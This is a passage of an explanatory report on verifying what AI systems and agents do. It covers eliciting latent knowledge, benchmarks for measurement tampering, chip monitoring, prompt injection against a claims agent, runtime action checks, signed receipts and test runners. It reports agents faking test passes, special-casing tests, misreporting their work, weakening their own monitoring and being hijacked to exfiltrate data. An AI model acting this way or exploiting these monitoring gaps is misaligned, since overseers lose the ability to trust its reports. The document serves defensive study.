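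The other remedy is the physical watermark described earlier, a random signal in the controller's commands that serves the same purpose as Sandia's coloured light. It works as long as the adversary can't learn the signal in time to compute how the plant would have responded. Both remedies also assume that the controller can be trusted. When the plant's operator is the suspect, as in nuclear safeguards, an outside party has to hold the keys and choose the signal.

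### The vault problem

An AI system may be trained partly to satisfy the sensors that report on it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond. Christiano, Cotra and Xu wrote the paper for the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend.

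An AI system runs the vault's doors, arms and other machinery. One part, the predictor, uses the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted footage, and another model learns to imitate their ratings. The system searches through many action sequences and carries out the one whose predicted footage this model rates highest.

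Many of these plans are too complicated for a person to follow, so people can judge them only by the footage. A plan that swaps the diamond for a fake, or makes the camera show a diamond when there is none, will look as good as one that stops the thief. The search favours whichever plan rates highest, so it can select a deceptive one even if nobody designed it to deceive.

Christiano and colleagues think installing more sensors is a sensible but unsatisfactory response, because it may stop working as AI systems find more sophisticated plans. They also think it is dangerous to depend on adding sensors faster than a powerful system can find ways around them.

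Some researchers would rather use information inside the predictor. To predict correctly that a tampered camera will show a diamond, the predictor must in some form represent the tampering. Information that a model has but does not report is called latent knowledge. The forum post *Some hacky ELK ideas* reduces the problem to asking whether there is a screen in front of the camera, and notes that the predictor has learned signs of a screen that people don't know to look for.

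Developers could train an additional component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They would train it on simple cases in which people are sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers correctly in complicated ones. The trouble is that at least two different reporters would do perfectly in training:

- The direct translator looks up what the predictor has worked out about the vault and puts it into human terms.
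- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from watching the footage, and gives that answer.

In every training case the person's conclusion is correct, so both reporters give identical answers and training does not favor the translator. Their answers differ when a plan produces footage that would fool a person. If the people who label the training cases make mistakes, training favors the simulator, which scores higher because it alone reproduces those mistakes.

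*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, June 2026) formalizes this worry in theorems. It defines an honest answer as one that gives the value the model considers most probable. The theorems concern an evaluator who rewards answers that match the evaluator's own best guess. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that follow a learnable pattern, every model that performs optimally will imitate the evaluator and be dishonest. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may produce either an honest model or an imitator, and the feedback does not determine which.

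Friedl and colleagues give the example of a model trained on an engineer's labels to classify code as correct or incorrect. Even if all the labels are right, the model could have learned to predict what the engineer would say. It would then classify code as correct when it has a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice.

The title overstates the theorem, which rules out only certainty, and only for training that judges models by their behaviour and has no preference between equally capable ones. The theorem doesn't cover methods that inspect a model's internals or reliably favour translators for some other reason. It also doesn't establish how likely the bad outcome is.

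There is some evidence that examining a model's internal calculations can reveal information it withholds. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The word appeared in neither the training data nor the prompt. The researchers recovered it both with methods that used only the model's outputs and with methods that examined its internal calculations. Their task was easier than the vault in one important way, because they knew that there was a secret, that it was one word, and what the word was. They could therefore tell when a method had succeeded.

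### The measurement tampering benchmarks

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) made the vault problem testable in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. Measurement tampering means making the measurements show a good outcome that did not occur. They built four text datasets in which each example has several yes-or-no measurements and a true answer.

| Collection | What the measurements check | How they can all be wrong |
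|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Whether a short program's "vault" still holds something as shiny and as hard as a diamond, and described as one | The program removes the diamond but leaves substitutes or alters the checks |
| Generated stories | What an auditor would find on a bank's website, by phoning the bank and in transaction records | An AI in the story fakes its profits |
| Text properties | Whether an edited text contains happy emotions, predictions and a film reference | Unrelated edits add the same features |
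| Function correctness | Whether a program passes its tests | The program passes every test but is wrong |

The last kind of error occurs, for example, when a function that should add two numbers doubles the first one instead, but passes the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4.

Each collection has a trusted part, where the measurements always match the truth, and an untrusted part, where they sometimes don't. This imitates the situation of a developer who understood what an AI system was doing early in training but can no longer follow it. The detector's builder sees the measurements but not the true answers for the untrusted part. The detector is scored by its AUROC at separating real successes from fake ones among examples where every measurement is positive.

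The experimenters started with language models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters, small by today's standards, and trained them to predict the measurements. They then compared two simple baselines with four other methods. Three of the four used a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal features as input.

The most successful method on most collections used examples of failed tampering. If two measurements indicate that the diamond is there and one indicates that it isn't, somebody has probably interfered. The experimenters trained a probe to tell such examples from trusted ones, hoping it would also recognise tampering that had falsified all the measurements. A second probe looked for successes that seemed unusual compared with the trusted ones. Before training a third probe, they erased the internal signal for "all measurements positive" so that the probe had to rely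 on something else. The remaining method, exclusion fine-tuning, retrained the model without some of the untrusted examples, to make it less likely to base its overall verdict on signs of tampering.

All four methods beat the baselines on the diamond programs. It is unclear how close they came to the ceiling, set by a detector trained on the true answers, because the paper describes the gap as large in one place and small in another. On the stories, all three probes beat the baselines but stayed well short of the ceiling, and exclusion fine-tuning did badly. On text properties, the probes for contradictions and for unusual successes helped somewhat. On function correctness, the simple baselines beat all the new methods.

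The mixed results may partly reflect the data. Roger and colleagues note that two of the collections, text properties and function correctness, contain no failed tampering that leaves strong evidence. They also wrote the false measurements into the examples, so no AI system was searching for a way past the detector. The benchmarks therefore show that internal features can carry information about tampering in models that weren't trying to hide it.

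Later work still uses a trusted set. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) checks whether a model reached an output by the same internal route as it does on trusted examples. It compares examples using influence functions, which estimate how much two examples depend on the same parameters. In the vault, a predictor might forecast a picture of a diamond because the diamond is there or because someone has tampered with the camera. The internal routes could differ even though the pictures match. An unusual route doesn't necessarily mean tampering, since a new but legitimate way to protect the diamond would also produce one.

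### An honest sensor and an altered scene

Attestation solves only part of the vault problem. If the vault's camera has a signing sensor, an authenticated internal link and attested software, the signature check will fail when the AI system replaces the footage before it reaches the people who judge it. But if the system puts a glass copy on the pedestal, the camera will sign an accurate picture of the copy, just as a phone with a signing camera will sign a picture of a television screen.

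One of the diamond programs contains both problems. It overwrites the functions that report the vault's shine and description, and it leaves behind a rock as hard as a diamond. Running the measurements in isolated code that the program couldn't alter would prevent the overwriting, but it wouldn't help with the hardness test, which already measures the rock correctly.

On the control map, the AI system that runs the vault's machinery can reach the first stage, the scene. Sandia's coloured light wouldn't help here either, because it would fall on the glass copy just as it would on the diamond. The light shows that the camera is watching a live scene, but not what the scene contains.

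A developer can narrow the gap by measuring something harder to imitate, such as how the stone conducts heat, or by having a person examine it. In Friedl and colleagues' example of a weather model, a station's wind gauge jams and always reads "no wind". If the developers check the model's answers against a second station, a capable model does better by discounting the broken gauge than by repeating its reading. This check helps only because the second station measures the wind independently.

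Developers may also use another AI system to watch the sensors. The *Singapore Consensus* on AI safety research (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) notes that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, and that their staff may struggle to verify that oversight. An AI monitor that sees only the signed footage might notice more than a human viewer would, but like the human, it would have no picture of the real diamond.

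### What AI chips could tell a regulator

Some proposals for governing AI depend on knowing how companies use their chips. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes an international agreement that would ban training runs above a set amount of computing. Countries would gather their AI chips in monitored data centres, and mechanisms in the hardware would check that nobody was using the chips for a banned run.

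Attested hardware could support part of this. A chip with its own key could prove its identity, so a regulator could count the declared chips and notice if the same one appeared in two places. The regulator could also use attestation reports to confirm that a data centre was running the firmware and programs it had declared.

But the same training program, with the same hash, can produce a small permitted model or a large banned one, so the regulator would also need a trustworthy record of how much computing the program had done and on what. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, say that current AI chips don't provide one. Even Nvidia's H100 has no sealed log, and someone who controls the host computer can reset, forge or suppress the chip's activity counters. Attestation of declared chips also provides no information about smuggled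 ones.

Monfared and colleagues distinguish four situations, according to what the regulator can trust.

| What the regulator can trust | What the evidence could support | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the host computer nor the chip | Response times suggest that suitable hardware worked on a test | Which chip answered, and what else was running |
| A TEE on the host computer | The host sent fresh tests and recorded the answers correctly | Whether the chip behaves as declared |
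| Host and chip in the maker's confidential mode | Both started with the expected protection | How the software used the chip, and whether its firmware accounts for this correctly |
| A host secured against tampering, with an untrusted chip | Somebody issued and timed the tests honestly | The finer details of the chip's activity |

### Testing a chip without trusting it

Most of their work deals with cases where the regulator can trust neither the host computer nor the chip. Their approach is to send the chip a task that requires a known amount of computation and measure how long the answer takes. A slow answer suggests that the chip was busy with something else or is less powerful than declared.

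One task is a search puzzle. The chip has to find an input whose hash falls below a target, which it can do only by trying many inputs, while the regulator can check the answer with a single calculation. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the chip makes *s* attempts a second, the average time is

T = 1 / (p × s).

If another job takes half the chip's capacity, *s* halves and the average time doubles. Each puzzle also contains a nonce, so nobody can prepare the answer in advance.

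A single solving time is unreliable because it depends heavily on luck. The standard deviation of solving times for such puzzles is about equal to their mean, so the relative uncertainty in an average over *n* puzzles is about 1/√*n*. After 100 puzzles it is about 10%, which is small enough to detect a chip working at half speed but too large to detect one that has diverted a twentieth of its capacity. The proposed rule accepts a chip if its average time is no more than the time expected at the minimum permitted speed. A chip running at exactly that speed would fail about half the time, so a regulator would want to allow a margin.

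Other tasks test different parts of the chip. Multiplying large matrices occupies the circuits that do most of the computation in AI training. A long chain of calculations, each needing the previous result, can't be sped up by adding processors. A memory test uses response time to check whether the chip keeps a block of data in its own fast memory, because fetching it from elsewhere takes longer. Holding the regulator's data leaves the chip less room for a secret model.

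These tests can show that the hardware did a certain amount of the regulator's work, but not what it did with the rest of its time, or whether a job was training a model or answering customers' questions. Monfared and colleagues say it would be hard to finish the work in time by sending it to ordinary processors, smaller chips or a remote cloud. A spare chip of the same model in the next rack might be fast enough. The researchers present their results as indications and don't claim that the tests would resist a determined adversary. The search puzzles also use a lot of electricity, and the more of a chip's capacity the regulator tests, the less remains for its owner.

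Most of the monitored party's advantage comes from physically possessing the chips. Its engineers can open a chip's casing, study it for months and throw away the ones they break. TEE.fail showed that someone with physical access to a server can extract its attestation keys, and Nvidia does not design its confidential mode to withstand advanced physical attacks. The IAEA manages the same problem by sealing its cameras and sending inspectors to check the seals. AI chips have no equivalent seals today, and a data centre may hold tens of thousands of chips.

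Barnett notes that countries may stop relying on chip monitoring if they think subversion is likely enough, so a monitoring scheme can fail even if nobody breaks it. Countries could then demand to see every job that runs on each other's chips. As a last resort, they could switch the chips off or disconnect them, and let inspectors from rival countries confirm this. Checking that a chip is unplugged requires far less trust in its maker than monitoring it does, but the owner loses all the benefit of using it.

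### How much extra sensors help

Both the Sandia engineers and the Alignment Research Center suggested using several sensors that watch the same thing. How much this helps depends on what the sensors share.

Suppose three sensors watch the vault, and an adversary has a 0.05 probability of compromising each of them. If these events are independent, the probability of all three failing together is

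0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125,

or one in 8,000. Now suppose that all three send their readings through one gateway, which an adversary has a 0.02 probability of controlling. Whoever controls the gateway can alter every reading, so the probability becomes

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.000125 ≈ 0.0201,

or about one in 50. That is some 160 times higher. A fourth sensor would lower it only from 0.0201 to 0.0200.

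The gateway also removes much of the warning that extra sensors provide. With independent sensors, an adversary who compromises any of them nearly always misses at least one, so the readings disagree. All three readings are false in only about 0.09% of the cases where something has gone wrong. With the shared gateway, that share rises to nearly 13%. In those cases, a detector that learns from contradictory readings, like the best one in the tampering benchmarks, would have no contradiction to use.

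If each sensor signs its readings before they reach the gateway, and the gateway holds none of the keys, someone who controls the gateway can block readings but not forge them. The risk of three false readings falls back to one in 8,000, and any blocked readings are a warning. Sensors can share other weaknesses, such as firmware from one supplier or a technician who services them all, and if a single flaw exposes all three, they are no safer than one sensor.

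An AI system that searches for highly rated plans is a harder case, because one plan can defeat several sensors at once. A good copy of the diamond, for example, may look real on three separately wired cameras. Sensors that measure different properties would make such a copy harder to produce. Nuclear inspectors follow a similar rule when they use "dual" containment and surveillance, in which two devices with no common way of failing, such as a seal and a camera, cover each route by which material could leave. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) records the approval of a dual system for a dry storage facility in Brazil.

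## Tool results and logs that AI agents and their monitors rely on

Many AI systems have no cameras or meters of their own. An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it act, for example by searching the web, running programs or sending payments. Most of what it learns about the world arrives as text. Suppose the insurer uses an agent to settle small claims. The agent reads the tenant's letter, asks the water company's online service how much water the building used that week, then pays the claim or passes it to a person.

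The model only writes a request. The software around it, known as the harness, contacts the water company and adds the answer to the model's next input. Zhu and Cai (2026) argue in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that any analysis should keep the model, the harness and the outside environment separate, because a change to the harness alone can change what the system does.

A monitor, who may be a person or another AI system, checks the agent's work. The monitor usually has a log of requests and answers, the agent's final message and sometimes the reasoning the model wrote before acting. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Zhu and Cai reviewed research up to August 2026 and found that the evidence that agents can use more tools is stronger than the evidence that anyone can verify the results. They call work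 verifiable only if "evidence outside the model's own narrative" can confirm it.

### What a signature on a tool result can expose

The agent may pay the wrong claim because the water company's figure is false. The meter may be broken, someone may have changed the figure on its way to the agent, or the model may have invented it without calling the service. If the water company signs its answers, a signature check will expose a changed or invented figure. But the check won't catch a false reading from a broken meter, because the company will have signed that too.

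The tenant's letter may be genuine and describe a real leak, but also contain a line, in type too pale for a person to notice, that tells the agent to approve the claim. This is prompt injection, which Nolan (2025) describes as hiding malicious instructions in websites, documents or emails to trick an AI agent. The tenant doesn't need access to the insurer's computers, because reading letters is the agent's job. If the tenant signed the letter with the hidden line in it, the signature will be valid. A signature check would help only if somebody else had added the line afterwards.

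A log can mislead the monitor if the system it describes also writes it. Suppose the log has an entry for the agent looking up the tenant's policy before paying. If the agent can write to the log, the entry may have been false from the start, and a signature made on the agent's own machine shows only that nobody has changed it since. Figuera (2026) points out in *Notarized Agents* that commercial tools for observing agents collect their records from the agent's own software or its operator's systems. The same fault or intruder that makes an agent misbehave can also falsify the record.

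### Separating instructions from data

Ordinary software can keep commands and data separate, but a language model receives both as one stretch of text. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) notes that models don't inherently distinguish trusted instructions from hostile content inside data. Developers have tried to add this distinction with methods such as Spotlighting, which Microsoft uses to mark untrusted text for the model, and StruQ, which puts instructions and data in separate parts of a structured prompt.

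The marks only help if the model follows them. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports a 1% success rate for attacks in Anthropic's tests, in which the attacker combined several known techniques and adapted them. At that rate, 100 independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of at least one success. Nolan reported that OpenAI said in December 2025 that some attacks on AI browsers would likely persist. According to The Decoder, the company also called deterministic guarantees against prompt injection "challenging".

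Another approach is to clean documents before the model reads them. In Bicakci's system for scoring grant proposals, software strips out hidden layers, comments and invisible characters, and flags sentences that look like orders to the evaluator. Its findings go into a report that becomes part of the signed record, so an auditor can see what an applicant tried. The software is a kind of artifact detector for text, and the applicant controls its input. A visible sentence that steers the model may look like a normal part of a proposal, and Bicakci accepts that the problem remains open-ended.

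Microsoft's FIDES relies less on the model's judgement. PYMNTS describes it as using information-flow control to prevent indirect prompt injection deterministically. With this method, software labels each piece of data by its source, carries the label over to anything derived from that data, and forbids certain actions when the label is untrusted. The drawback is that, under a strict rule, an agent that had read the tenant's letter couldn't pay the claim without outside approval, since any decision about the claim depends on the letter.

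### Checking actions outside the model

In *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, a specification published in February, Errico (2026) assumes that some attacks will mislead the model. The specification puts a security check between the model's request and the tool that would carry it out. It classifies the parts of an agent system by how far the check can rely on them.

| Level of trust | Parts of the system |
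|---|---|
| Trusted | The checking system, its keys and policies, and the operating system, network and hardware beneath it |
| Partly trusted | Tools; people who approve actions |
| Untrusted | The model and its outputs; the harness; user prompts; tool outputs; documents, emails and web pages; the agent's memory |

Errico trusts tools only partly because the check can control what the agent asks a tool to do but can't prevent a fault inside the tool. Human approvers are also only partly trusted, because somebody might deceive or pressure them. The water company's figure is a tool output, so it counts as untrusted even if its signature is valid.

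Before each action, the check receives the request details, the identities of the user and the agent, and the session history. It can allow the action, block it, change it, refer it to a person, or defer it until more information arrives. The history matters because actions that are harmless individually can be harmful in combination. In Errico's example, an agent is allowed to read customer records and to email business partners, but shouldn't email a partner just after reading them.

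The insurer's rule might let the agent pay up to £500 into the bank account on the tenant's policy and require a person's approval for anything else. Hidden text can't override this rule, because the rule depends only on the amount and the account number. The tenant could still use a hidden line to get an undeserved £400, so the rule limits the loss without detecting the injection.

Errico also recommends measuring how far an action has drifted from the user's request:

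d = 1 − cos(v(r₀), v(aₙ)),

where r₀ is the original request, aₙ is the latest action, and v is a model that turns each into a list of numbers. The cosine is close to 1 when the two lists point in nearly the same direction. An agent that uploads files to a stranger after a request for a sales summary should get a high score. But the insurer's agent is supposed to pay claims, so a payment based on a false water figure could get a low score and break no rule.

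Errico says the specification only partly addresses some threats, including altered files and service responses. It also does not settle how to trace data after a model has summarised or paraphrased it. The specification sets requirements but includes no tests of a working system.

Each place to run the check has trade-offs. A gateway between the agent and its tools is hard to bypass, but it misses calls to any tool the agent can reach another way. Code inside the agent can read the user's request and the model's reasoning, but a bug could cause the agent to skip it. A monitor in the core of the operating system is the hardest to avoid, but it records only low-level events, such as opening a file, and can't distinguish sending an email from querying a database. Errico therefore doesn't consider such a monitor sufficient on its own.

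### Receipts and protected logs

The specification requires a signed receipt for every action, and the value of a receipt depends largely on who holds the signing key. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, gives the key to the harness and keeps it from the model. For each tool call, the harness computes a message authentication code

m = MAC(K, id ∥ tool ∥ H(input) ∥ H(output) ∥ time),

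where K is the harness's secret key. Software then compares the agent's message to the user with the receipts. If the message cites a search that has no receipt, the model invented the search.

Basu tested this on 1,800 scenarios, 1,200 of which contained inserted errors. The software caught 94.2% of invented tool calls, 87.6% of wrong counts and 91.3% of false claims that a search had found nothing. Basu writes that changing the number of results stored in a receipt would invalidate it, but the published formula doesn't cover that number directly, so a careful verifier would recount the results from the original output.

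Some researchers propose zero-knowledge proofs, which can let someone verify that a particular model produced an answer without rerunning the model. Basu objects that the proofs take minutes per answer, and that a model can run exactly as declared and still produce a false statement.

An operator who controls the harness also controls its key, so Figuera would have the called service sign a receipt instead. The water company would put hashes of the question and the answer in the receipt, encrypt it so that only the insurer could read it, sign it, and publish it in a public log that independent witnesses countersign. The agent's operator could then neither invent a call nor alter the record of one. Creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds in Figuera's tests, excluding the time to send it to a public log.

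Figuera acknowledges that gaps remain. An agent that avoids the participating services leaves no receipts. The log's operator could return ten receipts when twenty exist, and all ten would pass verification. A service could also collude with the agent's operator. Adoption may be the biggest obstacle, because no service had joined as of May 2026 and services have little incentive to join.

An intact receipt may also not support the agent's conclusion. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) reports separately whether a receipt is intact and whether it supports the claim. It also warns that receipts can retain sensitive content, so the insurer would have to limit who can read them and how long it keeps them.

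Logs need protection too. A common method, which Errico recommends for the session history, links each entry eᵢ to the one before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ∥ eᵢ).

In a hash-chained log, changing an old entry changes every later hash. But whoever controls the whole log could rewrite it and recompute all the hashes without being detected, unless another party had kept a recent hash. The log is therefore safest on a system that the agent can't alter. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened their own monitoring.

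In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) built a protected log for coding agents. The agent works in an isolated container with no network connection, while software outside the container signs a record of every tool call. In three runs, an agent changed a test to make it pass, ran it, and then restored the original. The signed log recorded the change, which left no trace in the final files.

### Attesting the agent itself

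Remote attestation can show which software produced a log. If the insurer runs its agent in a TEE, the attestation report can cover the model, its standing instructions and its list of tools, much as Bicakci's covers the grant-scoring model and rubric. But an agent that obeys a hidden instruction in the tenant's letter is still running the approved software, so its report will match the one expected for that software.

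Li and colleagues try to attest the agent's behaviour as well. Their November 2026 proposal is for supercomputers, where researchers share storage and processors and an agent has all the access of the user who started it. It addresses what they call a "hijacked authorized agent", which an attacker has misled through poisoned data, a shared temporary folder, a compromised tool or a group of cooperating agents. The agent then sends secrets out through its encrypted connection to the language model's provider. Its credentials are valid, so it passes identity checks. Li and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't control the operating system's core, the job scheduler or the verifier.

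The AEGIS system starts with a signed profile of what a job may do, including which files, network addresses and tools it may use and how much data it may send. Probes in the operating system record the agent's file, network and program activity, and each machine sends a signed summary to a central verifier every second. The verifier issues random challenges to prevent delayed reports. It also looks for patterns across agents, such as one agent writing a file that another soon reads. When it finds a violation, it can have the scheduler slow the job, cut off its file access, suspend it or end it.

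Li and colleagues ran four attacks three times each, and AEGIS detected all 12. The median delay was about half a second, because they launched each attack halfway through a one-second reporting interval. With ten-second intervals, it was five seconds. The typical attack had sent 50 to 519 bytes by the time it was detected, depending on its type, but an attacker with a 100-megabyte-per-second connection could send 50 megabytes in half a second. The verifier used about 0.04% of processor time, but in a stress test the probes made reading files 28% slower.

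Six harmless workflows with 42 actions produced no false alarms, but that sample is too small to rule out a false alarm rate of several percent. The researchers designed both the attacks and the rules, and when they removed any one of four specialised rules in a controlled test, exactly one attack got through. The perfect score therefore shows that the rules fit these attacks, but it is much weaker evidence that they would stop new ones.

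AEGIS responds after a violation has begun, whereas Errico requires a check before the action. Both can miss an agent with valid credentials that acts on false input. Suppose a research agent reads a falsified data file in its own project folder and reaches a wrong conclusion. It has used permitted files and tools, so AEGIS has no violation to report. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is only as strong as the profile of permitted behaviour.

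### Did the agent's code pass its tests?

Suppose a coding agent has rewritten the function that calculates an insurer's payouts. A monitor must decide whether to release the new code, which has to pass 13 approved tests.

The agent's own message that all the tests passed is the weakest evidence. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 (37%) of 435 work reports from real conversations between developers and agents. They also studied 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them, and 69% of these overstated the task's success.

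How often agents misreport their work differs between products. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) compared agents' final messages with their command logs. It counted runs in which an agent claimed that tests had passed without running any, failed to mention a destructive command, or edited files and reported almost nothing. Gemini CLI did one of these things in five of 18 runs and Claude Code in two, while most of the 14 configurations never did.

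Asking the agent directly may help. Ghosh requested a final report after each of 55 runs in which an agent had written code to get around a test, and the agent admitted it in every report. When no report was requested, Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 mentioned none of their 52 cases.

A log from the agent's machine is better evidence if the agent can't write to it. The log can show that a test command ran and printed a result. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares an agent's report with the log of its earlier work. On 419 reports, the detector scored 93% on a measure that gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful reports. However, it can't correct a false log.

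An accurate log may still mislead, because the agent can change the code after the test and because the result depends on which test files were on the machine. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) includes a scenario in which a colleague's code fails one of 13 tests. The colleague adds a file, described as diagnostics, that quietly drops the failing test, and the run then shows 12 passes. A monitor that looked only for failures would approve the code.

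A separate test runner, on a machine outside the agent's control, can provide stronger evidence.

1. The monitor sends the runner a nonce, n, and the hash of the code it may release.
2. The runner fetches the code, checks its hash, and loads the approved tests from its own storage into a fresh container.
3. The runner runs the tests and signs the result, r, as σ = Sign(H(c) ∥ H(t) ∥ n ∥ r), where c is the code and t is the set of tests.
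4. The monitor checks the signature and the nonce, and compares both hashes with the code it may release and the approved tests.

Without H(c), someone could present a pass that came from different code. Without H(t), the runner might sign an accurate result for 12 tests when the monitor expected 13. The nonce matters less here than for a photograph, because the same code should usually give the same result under the same tests. But it does rule out a pass from before somebody updated a library that the code uses.

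The monitor also has to trust the runner. The tests execute the agent's code, which could interfere with the program that counts the passes, so the runner should isolate that program from the agent's code. Ghosh acknowledges that Truthgate's signed records don't prove that the signing keys stayed where they should. Attesting the runner would give some evidence that they did, unless an attacker had stolen a key or relayed a report from another machine.

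| Evidence | What it proves | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own statement | The agent produced this message | Whether any test ran, and on which code |
| Log from the agent's machine | A test command ran and printed this result, if the agent can't alter the log | Whether the code or the tests changed; everything, if the agent can alter the log |
| Runner's signed result, bound to the code's hash and a nonce | The runner's key signed this result for this code after the monitor's request | Which tests ran, unless the signature covers them; whether the runner is sound; whether the tests are good |

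A valid signature on a test result can be nearly useless if the tests are weak. Ghosh gave agents programming tasks whose tests no correct solution could pass, so any pass was a cheat. Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 such tasks, Opus 5.5 passed five of 180, and Haiku 5.5 passed two of 120. In every pass, the agent had written code that treated the tested case specially, for example by returning the expected answer for that input alone. A separate runner using the same tests would have signed all these passes, and its signatures would have been correct.

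*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) examined 504 steps of work by coding agents. It found no case in which an agent marked a test to be skipped, or in which the agent's version of the tests passed while the project's original tests failed. But in one case an agent reported that its only test passed, and the code then failed all three hidden tests.

Hidden tests make special-casing much harder because the agent doesn't know which inputs to prepare for. But an agent can still accurately report that the visible tests passed when hidden tests fail, and *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark for deception by AI agents, counts that report as honest. The monitor should therefore record which tests a claim covers.

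Even hidden tests can miss rare errors. If the payout function is wrong for 1% of claims, 100 randomly chosen tests will all pass about 37% of the time, because 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. It takes 299 tests to bring that chance below 5%.

Someone should also read the code. In Ghosh's study, a language model that read the full record caught all 55 cheats and wrongly flagged five of 202 honest runs, while fixed rules caught only 27 cheats. However, the cheats were easy to recognise, and the reviewing model came from the same family as the agents. Clear instructions can also prevent some cheating. On 60 of the impossible tasks, adding "This session is recorded." to Sonnet's instructions cut its cheats from 22 to six, and telling it not to special-case tests cut them to one.

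*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) proposes that a claim about a system should be no stronger than the weakest evidence it depends on. By that rule, a monitor with a valid signature and 13 limited tests could report that this code passed those tests, but not that it calculates payouts correctly.
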